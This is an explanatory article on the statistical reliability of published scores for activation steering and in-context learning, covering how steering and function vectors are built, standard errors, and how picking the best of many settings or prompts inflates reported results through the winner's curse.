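# Statistical reliability of reported results for activation steering and in-context methods

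## What do steering and in-context methods do, and how is a score for them produced?

Activation steering and in-context learning are two ways of changing what a language model does without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine that computation. Both methods leave the weights unchanged. Activation steering edits the intermediate numbers the model computes while making a prediction, whereas in-context learning changes only the prompt, by adding worked examples or rewording it.

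Steering and in-context methods are both quick to try. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports making a steering vector in about five minutes on one GPU, and a new prompt takes little longer than the time needed to type it. Researchers can therefore try many versions before they report one, which gives rise to many of the doubts about published scores.

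### Steering vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 open model from Meta used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer computes a vector from the activation it receives and adds it to that activation, so the activation is a running total (the "residual stream"). The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's activation at the top layer.

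Steering adds one more term to the running total. At some layer, while the model runs, the researcher sets

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

or, in the usual symbols, h ← h + λv. The steering vector v has as many entries as the activation. The steering strength λ is a single number, which papers also call the coefficient, factor or multiplier, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. The method rests on the hypothesis that properties such as honesty or refusal correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. That hypothesis holds better for some behaviours than for others.

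The usual way to find v is to take the mean activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the mean activation on examples that show its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues do this with two-option multiple-choice questions. They write each question out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour and once ending in the other letter, and record the activation a at that final letter. Over N questions,

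v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

Since the two versions differ by a single letter, whatever the question is about cancels in the subtraction. (The difference between "A" and "B" as letters cancels only if each of them is the matching answer about equally often.)

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same addition and difference of means, alongside newer ways of extracting v. One of these is to train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as v.

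### In-context learning, and the vectors made from it

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model outputs "Yellow". It infers the task from the two demonstrations (worked examples) in the prompt, without being told to name a colour. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested a model with no demonstrations ("zero-shot"), with one, and with as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

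The colour example comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), which tests whether a model compresses its demonstrations into a single activation. They gave the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the activation of the final arrow at some layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the recorded one, the task vector. Using a dummy query keeps information about corn out of the vector. Over 18 simple tasks, the task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for the bare query.

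Function vectors take more work to build. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from attention heads, the components that move information from one token position to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, from which it could hardly infer the task, and replaced one head's output with its stored average. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer measures how much that head contributes. They repeated this for every head, averaged the results over tasks, and kept the few heads with the largest rise. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. They added this vector to the activation at a layer about a third of the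 way up the model.

Function vectors raised the average accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks with no demonstrations in the prompt. Averaging the whole activation instead of selecting heads raised it to only 9.5%. These percentages cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten demonstrations, so 57.5% is closer to a share of in-context performance than to a raw accuracy. Todd and colleagues, however, report similar results without this filter.

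A function vector is a steering vector computed from demonstrations. Its score depends on the demonstrations and their wording, as any in-context result does, and also on where in the model the vector is added.

### One score from start to finish

Panickssery and colleagues, for example, scored the chat version of Llama 2 7B on corrigibility (willingness to let humans correct or modify the system) by giving it multiple-choice questions. A typical question was whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B.

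They computed a separate vector for each layer from 290 questions and kept 50 more for testing. They then used the test questions to choose a layer, steering at each one in turn with strengths −1 and +1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours. Larger strengths degraded the model's free-form writing, so they restricted the range.

With the setting fixed, they asked the steered model the 50 questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the letter of the corrigible answer. The score is the average of these 50 probabilities. It was 0.64 without steering, 0.91 at strength +1 and 0.20 at strength −1.

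This version involves no generated text and no grader. For a second version, Panickssery and colleagues dropped the answer options, let the model write a reply, and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 0 to 10 for corrigibility. The average rating was 2.82 without steering, 4.70 at +1 and 2.30 at −1. Negative steering had a larger effect than positive steering on the probability measure, but little effect on GPT-4's ratings. The model, vector and layer were the same, so what a reader would conclude about steering a model away from a behaviour depends a good deal on the measure used. GPT-4's ratings also depend on how the researcher words the grading instructions, which Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They compared a sample of the ratings with their own and found good agreement.

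An average score can also hide items on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied the same method to 36 behaviours, with 250 fitting examples and 500 test examples for each. They scored each item by the gap between the model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the matching and the opposite answer. The average effect was positive, but steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the items. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

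Researchers score plain in-context learning in much the same way, but without a vector. They choose the prompt wording, choose and order the demonstrations, run the model on the test items, compare its outputs with the correct answers, and average the results.

### How many choices there are

Deshpande and colleagues catalogued 14 choices in the steering pipeline alone, and held most of them fixed to keep their study manageable. The table lists the choices that matter most for interpreting a published score, with values that researchers have used.

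| Choice | Values in use |
|---|---|
| Layer | One layer, such as 13 of 32 (Panickssery and colleagues), or all layers at once (Deshpande and colleagues) |
| Strength | −1 and +1 (Panickssery and colleagues); ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 (Deshpande and colleagues) |
| Token position | Every token after the prompt (Panickssery and colleagues); the last token at each step (Deshpande and colleagues) |
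| Number of attention heads (function vectors only) | 10 for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 100 for Llama 2 70B (Todd and colleagues) |
| Prompt wording | Seven prompt types for fitting the vector (Braun and colleagues); 20 templates (Todd and colleagues) |
| Demonstrations | How many, which ones, and in what order |
| Random seed | Governs random draws, such as which examples go into a prompt; five seeds (Todd and colleagues) |
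| Grader | GPT-4 on a scale of 0 to 10 (Panickssery and colleagues); Claude Haiku 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 (Deshpande and colleagues) |
| Metric | Accuracy, probability of the matching answer, or logit difference |

A setting is one full combination of these choices, and a sweep runs a method at many settings and scores each one. A model with 32 layers and 8 candidate strengths has 32 × 8 = 256 settings. Adding a choice of two token positions and three prompt wordings raises that to 1,536. For in-context methods, choosing and ordering 4 demonstrations from a pool of 100 gives about 94 million possible prompts.

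Nobody tests every combination of settings, but some sweeps are large. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a sweep over all 152 layers of three Llama 2 models, not counting any variation in strength. Researchers also can't simply reuse a standard value from earlier work, because the choices interact. For example, Deshpande and colleagues used strengths of at most 1.0 when steering all layers together and between 7 and 19 when steering a single layer.

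### Selection sets, test sets and standard errors

A researcher who sweeps over settings needs a selection set (papers mostly call it a "validation set" or "development set") to choose the best setting, and a separate test set to score it. Steering also requires fitting data to produce the vector. Even if the fitting data is separate from the test set, the test set is not independent of the choice of layer or strength if the researcher used the test questions to make that choice.

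Even a clean test set gives only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the test could have contained. What a researcher wants to know is the score on that whole population. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the value that an unlimited sample would give. For an accuracy p on n items, each right or wrong,

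standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

The score on an item that the model gets right with probability p has variance p(1−p), and averaging n independent items divides that variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result, √(p(1−p)/n), which is in the same units as the score. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. An accuracy of 80% on 50 items has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 69% to 91%. With 500 items it narrows to roughly 76.5% to 83.5%, and with 5,000 to about 79% to 81%.

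For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as answer probabilities, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. When the scores are between 0 and 1, the formula for accuracies, if anything, overestimates the standard error.

### Where such a score can mislead

The most obvious problem is reporting only the best of many scores. If a researcher tests 256 settings on the same items and publishes the highest score, the winning setting probably did well partly by chance, so its published score is likely to be higher than its true score. Statisticians call this excess selection bias, or the winner's curse.

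Small test sets make scores imprecise even when no one has selected the best of several results. On 50 questions, the corrigibility score of 0.64 has a standard error of up to 0.07. The rise to 0.91 is hard to attribute to the choice of questions alone. Other results in the same experiment are less certain. For example, adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the sycophancy score from 0.69 to 0.62, which could be noise with 50 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) add in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that with fewer than a few hundred items, the usual formula tends to give error bars that are too narrow.

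When a model samples its answers at random, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model evaluations. Adding test questions reduces this noise, but it doesn't help with changes that shift every item at once, such as a vector fitted on other examples or a prompt in another format. The standard error from a single run leaves out the effect of such changes. Todd and colleagues report their 57.5% for GPT-J with a spread of 1.7 points over five random seeds. Over 20 other prompt templates, the average was 40.0% and the spread was 16.7 points.

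## How much does picking the best of many settings raise a score by chance?

Suppose a researcher tests 32 settings that all have a true accuracy of 50%, each on its own random sample of 50 items. A typical setting gets 25 items right, but some get 21 and others 29, depending on the items in the sample. The highest score is about 32 right on average, or 64%. Reporting that score overstates the method's accuracy by about 14 points, even though each setting's score is an unbiased estimate on its own.

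### When all settings are equally good

Unless the test is very small, a measured score behaves approximately like

measured score = true score + standard error × Z

where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If k settings have the same true score, the one with the largest Z wins. Its measured score exceeds its true score, on average, by

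selection bias = m_k × standard error

where m_k is the expected value of the largest of k standard normal draws.

If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, then all k independent draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, kφ(x)Φ(x)^(k−1), where φ is the density of a single draw. The mean of the largest draw is m_k. For two settings, m_k is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For one setting it is zero, because there is no selection to bias the score.

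For large k, the largest of k standard normal draws is roughly √(2 ln k). The chance that a draw exceeds x falls approximately as exp(−x²/2), and the largest draw should lie near the value that only one draw in k exceeds, so the formula comes from solving exp(−x²/2) = 1/k. It grows with k at about the right rate but is too high for sweeps of ordinary size, as the table shows. The table's last two columns give the selection bias in percentage points for a true accuracy of 50%, where the standard error is 7.1 points on 50 items and 1.6 points on 1,000.

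| Settings (k) | m_k | √(2 ln k) | Bias, 50 items | Bias, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| 110 | 2.54 | 3.07 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 20.0 | 4.5 |

On the 50-item test, picking the best of ten settings raises the score by 11 points by chance, and trying another 246 adds only 9 more. The number of test items affects this bias more than the number of settings does. With twenty times as many items, the bias is about 4.5 times smaller, however many settings are tried.

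The larger values of k in the table are realistic. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which looks for ways to find a good layer with fewer runs, compares shortlists of 5 and 15 steered runs with a full sweep of 110. Cutting a sweep from 110 runs to 15 would lower m_k from 2.54 to 1.74. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searches every layer at strengths −1 and +1, then nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2. The second stage scores each layer by adding its best gain at any positive strength to its best gain at any negative strength, then picks the layer with the highest sum. This takes two maxima per layer and a third across layers, and each favours lucky measurements. The search uses a separate validation split, so it inflates scores on that split but not on other items.

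A significance test on the best setting is unreliable unless it corrects for the number of settings tried. A single setting has a 5% chance of scoring more than 1.64 standard errors above its true value. Among 32 independent settings, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

### The exact version for accuracies

The number of correct answers on n items follows a binomial distribution, which the normal curve only approximates. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the exact expected maximum. Write F(j) for the probability that one setting gets at most j items right. The best of k independent settings gets at most j right with probability F(j)^k, and exactly j right with probability F(j)^k − F(j−1)^k. Therefore

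expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ j × [F(j)^k − F(j−1)^k]

with the sum running over j from 0 to n, and F(−1) equal to 0.

Yauney and Mimno propose this number as a baseline for prompt searches. They argue that the best of k prompts should beat the best of k random guessers, which is a harder target than the average guesser. For 100 items with two possible answers and 10 tries, their formula gives 57.5% for pure guessing, and the normal approximation gives 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%. In the example with 32 settings and 50 items, the exact answer is 64.5% and the approximation gives 64.6%, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes when accuracy is near 50%.

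Yauney and Mimno find that guessing on 1,000 items takes more than 10,000 tries to reach 57.5%. The normal formula gives about half a million.

### The optimizer's curse

Statisticians and economists knew about this effect long before anyone steered a language model. The name "optimizer's curse" seems to come from a 2006 paper on decision analysis by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. In their setting, a firm estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the firm should expect the chosen project to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler took the idea of "postdecision surprise" from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March.

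*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints parts of the 2006 paper, including its table of expected disappointment (0.85 standard deviations for three equal alternatives, 1.54 for ten), and adds a short proof of the general result. Applied to settings, the winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best setting, because it won, and its true score is at most that setting's true score. The winner's measured score minus its true score is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best setting, which averages zero if the measurements are unbiased. The proof does not assume a bell curve or independence.

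Selection can do more harm when measurements have systematic errors than when they are unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied algorithms that assign refugees to cities to raise employment. Researchers often evaluate such an assignment with a statistical model that predicts who would find work where. Bastani and colleagues built synthetic data in which no assignment could beat a random one, and this kind of evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. The optimisation had selected assignments for which the predictions were too high. Fitting a second model on separate data did not solve the problem, because its errors can be in the same direction as the first model's.

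Steering studies that use a language model as grader could have a similar problem. If the grader tends to overrate a certain style of reply, a sweep over steering strengths will tend to select the setting that produces that style most, and adding test items will not remove the error. The formulas in this section cover only the part of the excess that comes from noise.

### Settings scored on the same items

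The calculation so far assumed that each setting was tested on different items. Researchers normally use the same items for all settings, and settings with neighbouring layers or similar prompts mostly get the same items right, so the errors in their scores are correlated. A test that happens to contain easy items raises all the scores without changing which setting scores highest.

Ben-Haim reprints a small example from the 2006 paper in which two alternatives are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is usually too high. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so choosing between them causes no bias.

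For the general case, suppose that every pair of settings has the same correlation ρ between their errors. Each error can then be split into two parts,

Z = √ρ × C + √(1−ρ) × U

where C is the same for all settings and U is separate for each. C averages zero and plays no role in the choice, so only the second part contributes:

selection bias = m_k × standard error × √(1−ρ)

At ρ = 0.9 the last factor is 0.32, and the 14.6 points of the example become 4.6.

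At a correlation of 0.9, two settings near 50% accuracy disagree (one right, the other wrong) on 5% of items, which is two or three items on a 50-item test. Adjacent layers may well agree this closely, but distant layers, or prompts in quite different formats, probably don't. When equally accurate settings disagree on a share d of the items, the separate part of the standard error is √(d/(2n)).

The same effect shows up in image recognition, where researchers have reused a few test sets for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers of the time made very similar predictions, and that this similarity kept a test set useful for longer.

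Correlation between the settings' scores reduces the selection bias but doesn't change the standard error of the best setting's score. On 50 items, a score near 50% still has a standard error of about 7 points, because it includes the error that the settings share.

### Settings that really differ

Settings also differ in how good they are, which is why people run sweeps. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement noise and τ the standard deviation of the true scores across settings, and suppose both follow bell curves. The measured scores then have standard deviation √(σ²+τ²), and the highest measured score exceeds the average by m_k√(σ²+τ²).

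True differences account for a fraction τ²/(σ²+τ²) of the variance in measured scores. With bell curves, the same fraction of any setting's measured lead is real on average (this is ordinary regression to the mean). The winner's lead therefore splits into

real gain = m_k × τ²/√(σ²+τ²)

selection bias = m_k × σ²/√(σ²+τ²)

If 32 settings are each scored on 50 items, so that σ = 7.1 points, and their true scores have a spread of τ = 10 points, the measured scores have a combined spread of 12.3 points. The winner then leads the average setting by 2.07 × 12.3, or about 25 points. About 17 of these points are a real improvement, so the sweep was clearly worthwhile, but the other 8 are due to chance and inflate the published score.

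If the settings use the same items, σ√(1−ρ) replaces σ in both formulas. The table shows some combinations for 32 settings with accuracies near 50%. All numbers except ρ and the item counts are in percentage points, rounded.

| Items | ρ | True spread τ | Winner's lead over the average | Real gain | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 14.6 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 25.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
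| 50 | 0.9 | 10 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The 15 points in the opening example are therefore close to a worst case for a sweep and test of that size. When the settings are similar but their true scores differ widely, the bias on the same 50 items is about one point, which a reader could reasonably ignore. The bias dominates when the settings are nearly tied and the test is small. In the fourth row, more than half of the winner's lead is luck, even though the settings are highly correlated. That row probably resembles much of the tuning of strengths and prompt wordings, where a researcher already has a working method and is trying to gain a few more points.

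The bias shrinks as the alternatives' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler show this with three alternatives whose true values are −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen alternative's estimate exceeds its true value, is 0.85 at a tie, 0.54 at Δ = 1, 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. The chance of choosing the truly best alternative rises from 33% to 73%, 92% and 98%. The best alternative therefore has to be two or three standard errors ahead before the bias becomes negligible. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these disappointment values. They replace the 2006 paper's figures of 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2, which came from a simulation in which a reader noticed an error.

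The old values instead match the gap between the winning setting's estimated score and the true score of the best setting. This gap leaves out the loss from choosing the wrong setting. Readers of a steering paper usually want to know how well the published setting works, so the relevant number is the larger one, the gap between the winning setting's estimated score and its own true score.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that, for models scored on the same items, the expected excess of the winning score over the best model's true score is never larger when true scores differ than when they are tied. The proof requires much weaker assumptions than a bell curve. The paper also shows that among tied models, the total excess in correct answers grows with the square root of the number of items, so the first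 quarter of the items produces about half of it. The excess per item shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

The assumption that true scores follow a bell curve is doubtful for sweeps over layers. Often a few neighbouring layers work and most of the others do little, as Panickssery and colleagues found around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. Layers that are far behind have hardly any chance of scoring highest by luck, so they add very little to the bias. If 4 of 32 layers are nearly tied at the top and the other 28 are far behind, the relevant multiplier is close to m_4 = 1.03, not m_32 = 2.07. Counting every run in a sweep can therefore overstate the bias. But researchers seldom report everything they tried, so counting only the settings that a paper mentions can understate it.

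### The bias in a real choice between prompts

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on actual language-model settings. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, in eight settings that combined a sampling temperature of 0 or 0.7, zero or five demonstrations, and step-by-step reasoning or none. They scored all eight on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and treated these as the true scores. Then they drew 64 questions at random, picked the setting that did best on them, and repeated this 20,000 times.

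The winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true score of the best setting. The winning setting's true score was 0.4 points below the best, so its measured score was about 3.5 points too high. The average standard error was 6.0 points, and eight tied settings with independent errors would have produced a bias of 1.42 × 6.0, or 8.5 points. The correlation between the settings' errors reduces that to 5.2 points, and the true differences between the settings reduce it further to 3.5. On three other benchmarks with the same number of questions, the winning setting's measured score was between 1.6 and 2.2 points too high.

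The result was much worse when each setting got its own eight questions, with the winner's score 21 points too high. This is partly because each setting had fewer questions and partly because the settings' scores were no longer correlated.

Viakhirev and colleagues also found that the normal approximation usually predicts too much bias on very small tests. The overestimate is largest when scores are close to 100% and have little room to rise. In three groups of small image and medical classifiers, all more than 95% accurate and each tested on eight items, the approximation predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points over the best true score, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. Across all their experiments, the typical ratio of actual to predicted excess rose from 0.60 with 16 test items to 0.96 with 1,024.

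Whatever the shape of the noise, the bias from picking the best of k settings provably can't exceed √((k−1)/2) standard errors, as long as the settings have independent errors and equal standard errors. For eight settings the limit is 1.87, not far above the 1.42 expected with normally distributed noise. For 32 settings it is 3.94, almost twice the normal value, so it is of little use as an estimate for a long sweep.

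### Loops that select again and again

Some systems improve their own prompts by trial and error, keeping whichever version scores better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied how the winner's curse affects these systems. In each round of their experiments, a language model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a small selection set. If the best one beats the current instruction, it replaces it, and the next round uses the same selection set. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used, which gave them a good estimate of the true accuracy.

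For a single round with fresh items, they derive the formula given above, m_k × σ²/√(σ²+τ²), where τ is the spread of the rewrites' true effects. σ includes only the error that the rewrites do not share, because shared error cancels when the loop compares them.

Accepting only apparent improvements raises the bias further, even when there is just one candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a rewrite that is one standard error, e, worse than the current instruction. Its measured gain is unbiased, so on average it shows a loss of e. The loop accepts it only if the noise is larger than +e, which happens about one time in six. Among those accepted cases, the noise averages 1.53e, so the loop records an average gain of about half a standard error for a change that lowers the true score by one standard error.

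The harm depends on how many candidates are bad, and in these experiments most were. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. Researchers who report a steering vector only when it beats the unsteered model select results in the same way. If most new vectors don't work, the published effects will be overstated by more than m_k suggests.

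Hu and Tang compared the formula's predictions, adjusted for acceptance, with what happened in the first round of 72 cases in which the loop accepted a change. With 16 selection items, accepted changes overstated their gain by an average of 9.1 points, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 items, the overstatement was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 items it was 0.1 against 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. In one setting the overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9, and in another it was 12.9 against 7.0, though each setting had only a handful of cases.

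Overstatements do not simply add up across rounds, because the current instruction won partly by luck and a new version has to beat that lucky score on the same items. With 16 items, accepted changes to an instruction that had itself won an earlier round overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 implied by a fresh selection set. The loop is therefore less likely to accept a change because of luck, but it may also reject some real improvements. Hu and Tang could not establish whether that loss was significant.

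They then ran a study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight repetitions for each of four combinations of model and task. By the end of the loops, the score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Held-out accuracy sometimes improved even when the selection score greatly overstated it. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they seek, loops with 16 items gained about 14 points of held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the smaller of two models gained 24 points and the larger one 20, so the noisier selection with 16 items reduced the real gain as well as distorting the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no loop gained more than about 3 points with any size of selection set.

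The most misleading results came from loops that started with a good instruction and so had little left to gain. Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, refined an instruction from one of its earlier runs. In the first four repetitions with 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, a task of sorting messages from bank customers. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points.

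The internal scores of two established prompt-optimisation tools also overstated their gains. GEPA rewrites instructions in response to failures and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation items, that score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, of which 19.2 were real, and a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, of which 1.2 were real. MIPROv2, which searches through a fixed pool of proposed instructions, returned programs for Banking77 that were 1.6 points worse than the starting point, although their validation scores had risen by 5 points. The original GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these numbers are not evidence against its published gains.

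GEPA's large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula treats the candidates as fresh draws, but GEPA had already used the same validation items to decide which instructions to develop further.

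## How far have in-context learning results been overstated by prompt selection?

A search over prompts can make an in-context result look better than it is in two ways. First, the researcher may have used labelled examples (questions with known answers) that a "few-shot" claim implies were not available. The score can still be accurate, but the method needed more data than its name suggests. Second, the researcher may report the winning prompt's score on the same questions used to select it, which adds the selection bias calculated above. Critics often merge these problems, though they have different remedies. Researchers can correct the first by counting the extra data, but the second requires scoring the chosen prompt again on new questions.

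Undeclared data can be a problem on its own, as it was with CLIP, an image model from 2021. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) reports, based on CLIP's published code, that its developers used ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images to tune the prompts behind its "zero-shot" accuracy. The developers put the gain from tuning prompts at 5%. If they scored CLIP on other images, its accuracy is a fair estimate of what tuned prompts achieve, but a user without labelled images should expect lower accuracy.

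### Choosing a prompt from five examples

Perez and colleagues call few-shot learning "tuned" when a study chooses its prompt with a large labelled set but counts only the demonstrations inside the prompt as its examples. In "true few-shot learning", the same few examples are the only labelled data available for everything, including choosing the prompt. Perez and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost under this stricter rule.

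"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter relative of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on 41 relations from LAMA, a benchmark of fact recall. For the relation "place of birth", the model completes a sentence such as "The birthplace of Dante was". Each relation had up to 16 candidate wordings, 12 on average, some written by hand and others mined from Wikipedia or paraphrased automatically. Each prompt gave five solved examples in the chosen wording before the question.

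With only five labelled examples, a researcher can still compare wordings by hiding some of the answers from the model. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, asks for the fifth, and records how improbable the model found the correct answer. Each example takes a turn as the hidden one, so that for a given wording

cross-validation loss = (1/5) × Σ −log p(answer i | question i, the other four examples)

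The wording with the lowest loss wins. Perez and colleagues used probabilities because accuracy on five examples would produce many ties. Their other rule, minimum description length, predicts each example only from those before it:

description length = (1/5) × Σ −log p(answer i | question i, examples 1 to i−1)

The model gets no demonstrations for the first example and four for the last. The name comes from data compression, where correct answers take fewer bits to encode when the model assigns them higher probability. Perez and colleagues averaged both losses over all 120 orders of the five examples, so that no wording scored best because of a lucky order.

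Both rules chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions. Their gain over an average prompt was only 20–40% of the best prompt's gain. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

The small average gain was also unreliable. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation beat the average prompt in only about 56% of cases, and in about 27% it lowered accuracy by around 13%. The largest model had worse drops, with the chosen prompt scoring 40% below average one time in twenty. Neither penalising prompts whose loss varied a lot nor using more computation helped. Raising the number of labelled examples from 5 to 40 brought no consistent improvement either, although Perez and colleagues could afford to test this only on the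 smaller models.

Perez and colleagues found a similar problem outside in-context learning. They tested ADAPET, a method that retrains a language model on 32 examples per task and had the best few-shot results at the time on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Its developers had used validation data to decide when to stop training and how many words to mask. When Perez and colleagues made these two choices from the 32 examples alone, performance dropped by 2–10% across the tasks. The best of the 16 combinations of settings had an average score of 77.2. Selecting a combination by minimum description length gave 73.4 and by cross-validation 73.0, both slightly below the 73.9 expected from a random choice.

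This put ADAPET behind two earlier methods it had appeared to beat or match, which had published averages of 74.1 and 76.8. The comparison is not entirely fair to ADAPET, because Perez and colleagues suspect that the designers of the earlier methods also used validation data.

### How much of that gap is luck?

The 5 to 7 point gap on LAMA between the best prompts and those chosen from five examples is due partly to the real value of extra labels and partly to the winner's curse. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt for each relation by its accuracy on about 120 test questions, then scored it on those same questions. The prompts chosen from five examples did not have the advantage of being selected on the test questions.

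The formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of how much of the gap is luck. If 5 to 7 points are the 60–80% of the gap that remained, the best prompt led the average one by 6 to 12 points. Assuming a typical gap of 9 points, 12 prompts, accuracies between 20% and 50%, and a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between the errors of any two prompts, about 1 to 3 of the 9 points are luck. Averaging over 41 relations doesn't remove the luck, since the maximum is biased upwards in every relation. Under these assumptions, most of the gap would still be real, but the loss from having only five labels would be a few points smaller than reported.

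Chance also affects the 21% figure. When several prompts are nearly tied, a 120-question test often ranks the wrong one first, so even a rule that always picked the best prompt would often miss the one that scored highest. The large drops below the average prompt are harder to explain by chance, because 13 points is about three standard errors on a test of that size.

### Prompts that do no better than the luckiest guesser

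Yauney and Mimno studied how maximum scores are reported, separately from how many labels a method used. Their random baseline, described above, is the expected score of the best of k random guessers. They applied it to six models with about 7 billion parameters, three of them tuned to follow instructions, on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite. The smallest task had 32 items, and none had more than 200. They compressed the models to 4-bit precision to make the test harder.

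The 288 experiments covered six models and 16 tasks, using prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. Each experiment compared up to 200 prompts that differed only in their randomly drawn demonstrations, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. On a task with two options and 200 items, the best of 200 random guessers would score about 60%. A best prompt with 58% accuracy would therefore be well above the usual 50% chance baseline but below the score expected from the best random guesser.

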